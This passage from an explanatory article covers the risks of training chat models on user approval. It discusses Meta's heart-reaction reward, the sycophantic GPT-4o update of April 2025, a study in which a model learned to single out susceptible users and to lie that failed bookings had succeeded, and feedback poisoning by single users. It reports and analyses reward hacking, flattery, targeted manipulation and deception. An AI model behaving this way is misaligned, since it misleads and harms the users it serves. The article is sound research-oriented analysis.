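Jackson and colleagues say they are adapting the loop to longer interactions and exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Cursor does not appear to have published further results from the live loop. When Cursor announced Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it attributed the model's improvement to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. The Decoder reports in *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* that SpaceX has since bought Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion. It also reports that Cursor tested Composer 2.5 as a cheaper model that carries out plans written by a stronger one.

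## Chat models trained on user approval

Meta and OpenAI have both trained chat models on reactions such as a thumbs-up, which users provide for free and in greater numbers than any team of annotators could. But a user who presses thumbs-up may know only that the answer was pleasant to read, whereas a programmer who keeps an edit has usually seen the code run.

An early attempt to train a translation model on real users' ratings did not improve its translations, and shuffling the ratings at random gave the same result. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used 148,000 ratings, from one to five stars, that eBay shoppers gave to product titles machine-translated into Spanish. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' ratings. Shoppers gave one title, for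 bush beans, an average of 1 star, while the experts gave it 4.7. The shoppers may have been rating the product, its photograph or the purchase. But the experts also agreed little with one another, so these titles, mostly strings of keywords, were hard for anyone to rate.

Kreutzer and colleagues had more success with shoppers' behaviour. They rewarded a translated title for using the words of the search when a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on that title. Training on eBay's logged translations, without any feedback, raised a measure of how well titles matched searches from 46 to 63 out of 100. Adding the reward raised it to 68 and hardly changed the general quality of the translations.

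### Predicting a heart

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model for its chatbot, Meta AI, on heart reactions. Users leave a heart by holding a finger on a response, and do so for about one message in a thousand. Meta preferred hearts to thumbs because hearts had the strongest link with users coming back. If the share of a new user's messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a product are more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

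The method has three steps:

1. A reward model with 8 billion parameters learns to predict the probability that a response will receive a heart. Its training data are a million past messages, of which Meta selected 10% with hearts so that the model would see enough of them.
2. Two other reward models, trained on annotators' judgements, score helpfulness and safety. Each of the three reward models has its own set of prompts.
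3. For each prompt, the policy writes four responses and trains on the best one, with a KL penalty.

This is a single round of periodic training. The hearts in the data were reactions to earlier models, so Meta did not learn how people would react to the new behaviour until it tested the finished policy.

Han and colleagues split the pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data, kept one response from each, and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the original comparisons. But the labels came from annotators who had compared two answers to the same prompt, and a user who reacts to a response with a heart makes no such comparison.

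The heart model also predicted how people would react to new versions of the chatbot. Across ten versions, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. But Meta had not trained any of these versions to raise the score, so the result does not rule out the overoptimisation described earlier.

### More hearts, less help

Meta trained three policies that differed only in the weight on hearts, and randomly assigned each user to one of them. Each policy answered at least a million prompts.

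| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million responses | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The largest weight increased hearts by 28%, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 37%. The interval for the smaller weight is 1% to 19%. Both intervals assume that prompts are independent, but Meta randomised users, and one user can send many prompts. The true uncertainty is therefore larger, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

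The zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary, so the 4% and 16% losses of helpfulness that Han and colleagues report mean little as percentages. The difference in reward is easier to interpret. Under the helpfulness model, a gap of 0.25 points corresponds to about a 56% chance that the original policy's answer is preferred to the most heart-seeking policy's.

The extra hearts came mainly from role-play, relationship support and companionship. The policies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their responses hardly changed in length. The heart model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so training on it did little to reward accuracy. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, which rarely receive hearts from users. Meta tried to remove such examples from the data, with little benefit, and then relied on the safety reward to offset the bias.

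The policy exploited the reward by learning to say goodbye. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one, although the user's decision to leave probably caused much of this association. In some conversations, the policy with the largest weight said goodbye at every turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. Both policies trained to earn hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, whereas Composer had learned to ask too many.

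The additional goodbyes explain little of the 28% increase in hearts, though. If "bye" doubled the chance of a heart, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts per million responses. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone. The experiment did not test whether these changes made users better off or more likely to return.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

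On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, a term that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for models that pursue human approval single-mindedly. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The update also made other changes, including to the model's memory of users and its training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward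 signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI named thumbs data as a likely contributor but did not claim it was the only cause. It did not publish its reward weights or a test that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot measure how much the data contributed. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who concluded from OpenAI's second explanation that the company had not used thumbs data as an additional reward before. Lowe considers any training on thumbs-up data risky, whereas OpenAI described thumbs data in its first explanation as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models.

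### Why the checks did not stop the release

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who received the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI released the model despite these reports, mainly because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

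The A/B test's measures also overlapped with the training reward, as they did in Cursor's live comparisons. They included thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, so if users rewarded agreement, sycophancy would look like an improvement. OpenAI does not list this weakness as a cause, but it follows from the company's description of its process.

OpenAI monitored the new model for two days after the release. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it tried to reduce the harm quickly by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

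OpenAI then promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates. It planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight in its feedback. OpenAI did not commit in either explanation to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

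### Why a KL penalty does not correct the target

Meta's policy learned to say goodbye even though training included a KL penalty. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference, but within that limit the policy still moves in whatever direction increases the reward.

The formula for the Gibbs policy makes this precise. Let r be the measured reward and v the real value of a response to the user. As the penalty weakens, 1/β rises, and the average real value changes at the rate

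dE[v]/d(1/β) = E[v·r] − E[v]·E[r],

with each average taken over the policy's current responses. The right-hand side is the covariance of v and r. It is negative when responses with high measured rewards tend to have low real value, and then weakening the penalty makes the policy worse.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. A candid answer has a real value of 1 but a measured reward of 0.5, because users rarely enjoy it. A flattering answer has a real value of 0 but a measured reward of 1.

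| | Reference policy | β = 2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flattering answers | 20% | 24% | 40% | 97% |
| Average measured reward | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Average real value | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

A strong KL penalty keeps the damage small, but no finite β makes the policy better than the reference. The penalty helps more with ordinary overoptimisation, because it can stop the policy before approval and quality diverge.

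Changing the weights on the rewards can correct a policy that favors the wrong kind of answer. Suppose a candid answer leads by 1 point on the primary reward, a flattering one leads by 2 points on user approval, and the reference policy gives each half the time. With a weight of 0.3 on approval, the candid answer leads by 0.4 overall, and at β = 0.1 the policy gives it 98% of the time. With a weight of 0.6, the candid answer trails by 0.2 and the policy gives it only 12% of the time. OpenAI's explanation, in which several changes weakened a primary reward, is consistent with such a reversal. Meta also found that trying several weights effectively limited reward hacking by its policy. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high.

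### Targeting susceptible users

Most users may approve of good responses while a few approve of bad ones. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns in this situation by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, now several generations old, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from simulated users. In one setting, users described a harmful habit, and some rewarded the model for encouraging it.

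When only 2% of users gave such feedback, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged the habit, while giving other users appropriate advice. This happened even when the background information did not imply that the user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

The Gibbs policy helps explain why a small minority of susceptible users is enough. Its formula applies to each prompt separately, and here the prompt includes the information the model has about the user. Flattering one susceptible user therefore brings the same reward and the same KL penalty whether such users are 2% of the total or all of them. The change is hard to detect from the average KL divergence. In the business-plan example at β = 0.1, the divergence is 1.45, but the average would be 0.03 if the policy changed in this way for only 2% of users.

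Williams and colleagues found that the usual safeguards were unreliable. Mixing in safety data, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on public safety tests. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored no differently from the starting model on sycophancy and toxicity. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful often helped, but in a travel-booking task it changed the form of the deception the model learned, from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to talking users out of booking.

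These experiments show that training can produce targeting, but not how often real users would reward it. The researchers wrote the scenarios to make the reward exploitable, and they describe one of the four settings as unrealistic. Later evidence from real services concerns milder behaviour, and neither Meta nor OpenAI reports testing whether its model treated susceptible users differently. Williams and colleagues also point out that paid annotators are usually safer in one respect, because a model normally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer and so can't adapt it to that person's weaknesses.

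### A small model that learns every night

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied small models over as much as a year of daily updates. Each day a Qwen3 model attempted 30 tasks, and each night it trained on the attempts a judge accepted. Most runs used a 0.6-billion-parameter model that shopped for simulated customers. It initially scored about 13 out of 100 because it rarely completed a purchase.

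When the judge had access to the true outcome, the score rose to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work after receiving the customer's reaction, the score rose for several days and then declined. In the year-long runs, the score ended at 5, below where it had started.

Kongsilp then used a separate model with fixed weights to read the customers' reactions. One version counted warm thanks after a failed attempt as approval. In three of five runs, the shopping model trained on one to three such failures on the first night, and its score fell almost to zero and never recovered. A later version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the scores of runs that used the true outcome.

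Those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. Clear approval was rare, so the runs learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 for the runs that received the true outcome. Kongsilp does not know whether this scarcity caused the decline, because some earlier runs had even fewer lessons and kept their gains for two weeks.

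Customers also have to be able to see whether the task succeeded. In a second test, the model changed bookings and orders in a database that the simulated customer could not see. The reader interpreted the customers' thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 23% of test tasks before training and 4% after. When conversations were judged by their true outcome instead, its completion rate still fell to 13%, perhaps because about three-quarters of its training examples came from airline bookings and it became worse at other tasks.

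A weak model is especially vulnerable when users thank it after failed conversations. For retail orders, the reader found approval after 50% of successful conversations and 6% of failed ones. At these rates, failures make up 35% of the conversations a model learns from if it succeeds 18% of the time, and 70% if it succeeds 5% of the time. A model that gets worse therefore learns from a larger share of failures, which can make an early mistake permanent. In the shopping runs with a reader, six of the seven that learned from a failure on the first night ended with scores of 3 or below. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned from any conversation.

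The results come from very small models and simulated customers, with three to five runs in most conditions. The successful reader's instructions contained an example almost identical to the polite reactions that had misled the previous version. Larger models may judge themselves more accurately, and real customers may be more or less polite than the simulated ones.

### When a few users dominate the feedback

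Some user feedback is deliberately misleading. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user with no special access can change a shared model's behaviour for everyone through ordinary feedback.

This problem is worse because reactions are rare. If people leave a heart on one message in a thousand, someone who reacts to every message contributes as many hearts as 1,000 typical users who send the same number of messages. Developers can limit each account's influence and check whether unrelated users react in the same way. Meta kept adversarial examples in its heart data and relied on the safety reward to counteract them, but a reward for avoiding harmful content gives little protection against false claims that look harmless.

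### What annotators miss

Feedback from annotators, the alternative to user feedback, has its own biases. Annotators follow researchers' guidelines and judge answers they don't need. Users have their own goals and know things about their situation that annotators cannot. They also respond to far more situations than developers could plan for. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and OpenAI says the GPT-4o episode made it recognise how many of them were asking for deeply personal advice. Feedback after the release also helped OpenAI discover the sycophancy its own tests had missed.

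Written feedback can contain more information than a heart or thumbs rating, but it is not always easy to learn from. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) extracted users' reactions from two large collections of real conversations. Using the content of the feedback, such as a request for clarification, improved performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Corrections are more useful than approval because they show what the answer should have been. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a code-completion model on the code that programmers at Tencent eventually left in place, whether or not they had accepted the model's suggestion. Another language model extracted the part of this code that the original suggestion should have contained. Programmers then accepted 35.7% of suggestions, up from 25.7%. Programmers have a reason to correct a flattering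 or careless suggestion because their code has to work, but a chat user asking for an opinion may have no such reason.

A model can also learn from the results of its actions instead of from user approval. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a model writes down lessons from text describing those results, then trains itself to act on the lessons without seeing them. It improved over successive rounds without a reward model, but the tests covered only two text games, both of which reported the result of every move.
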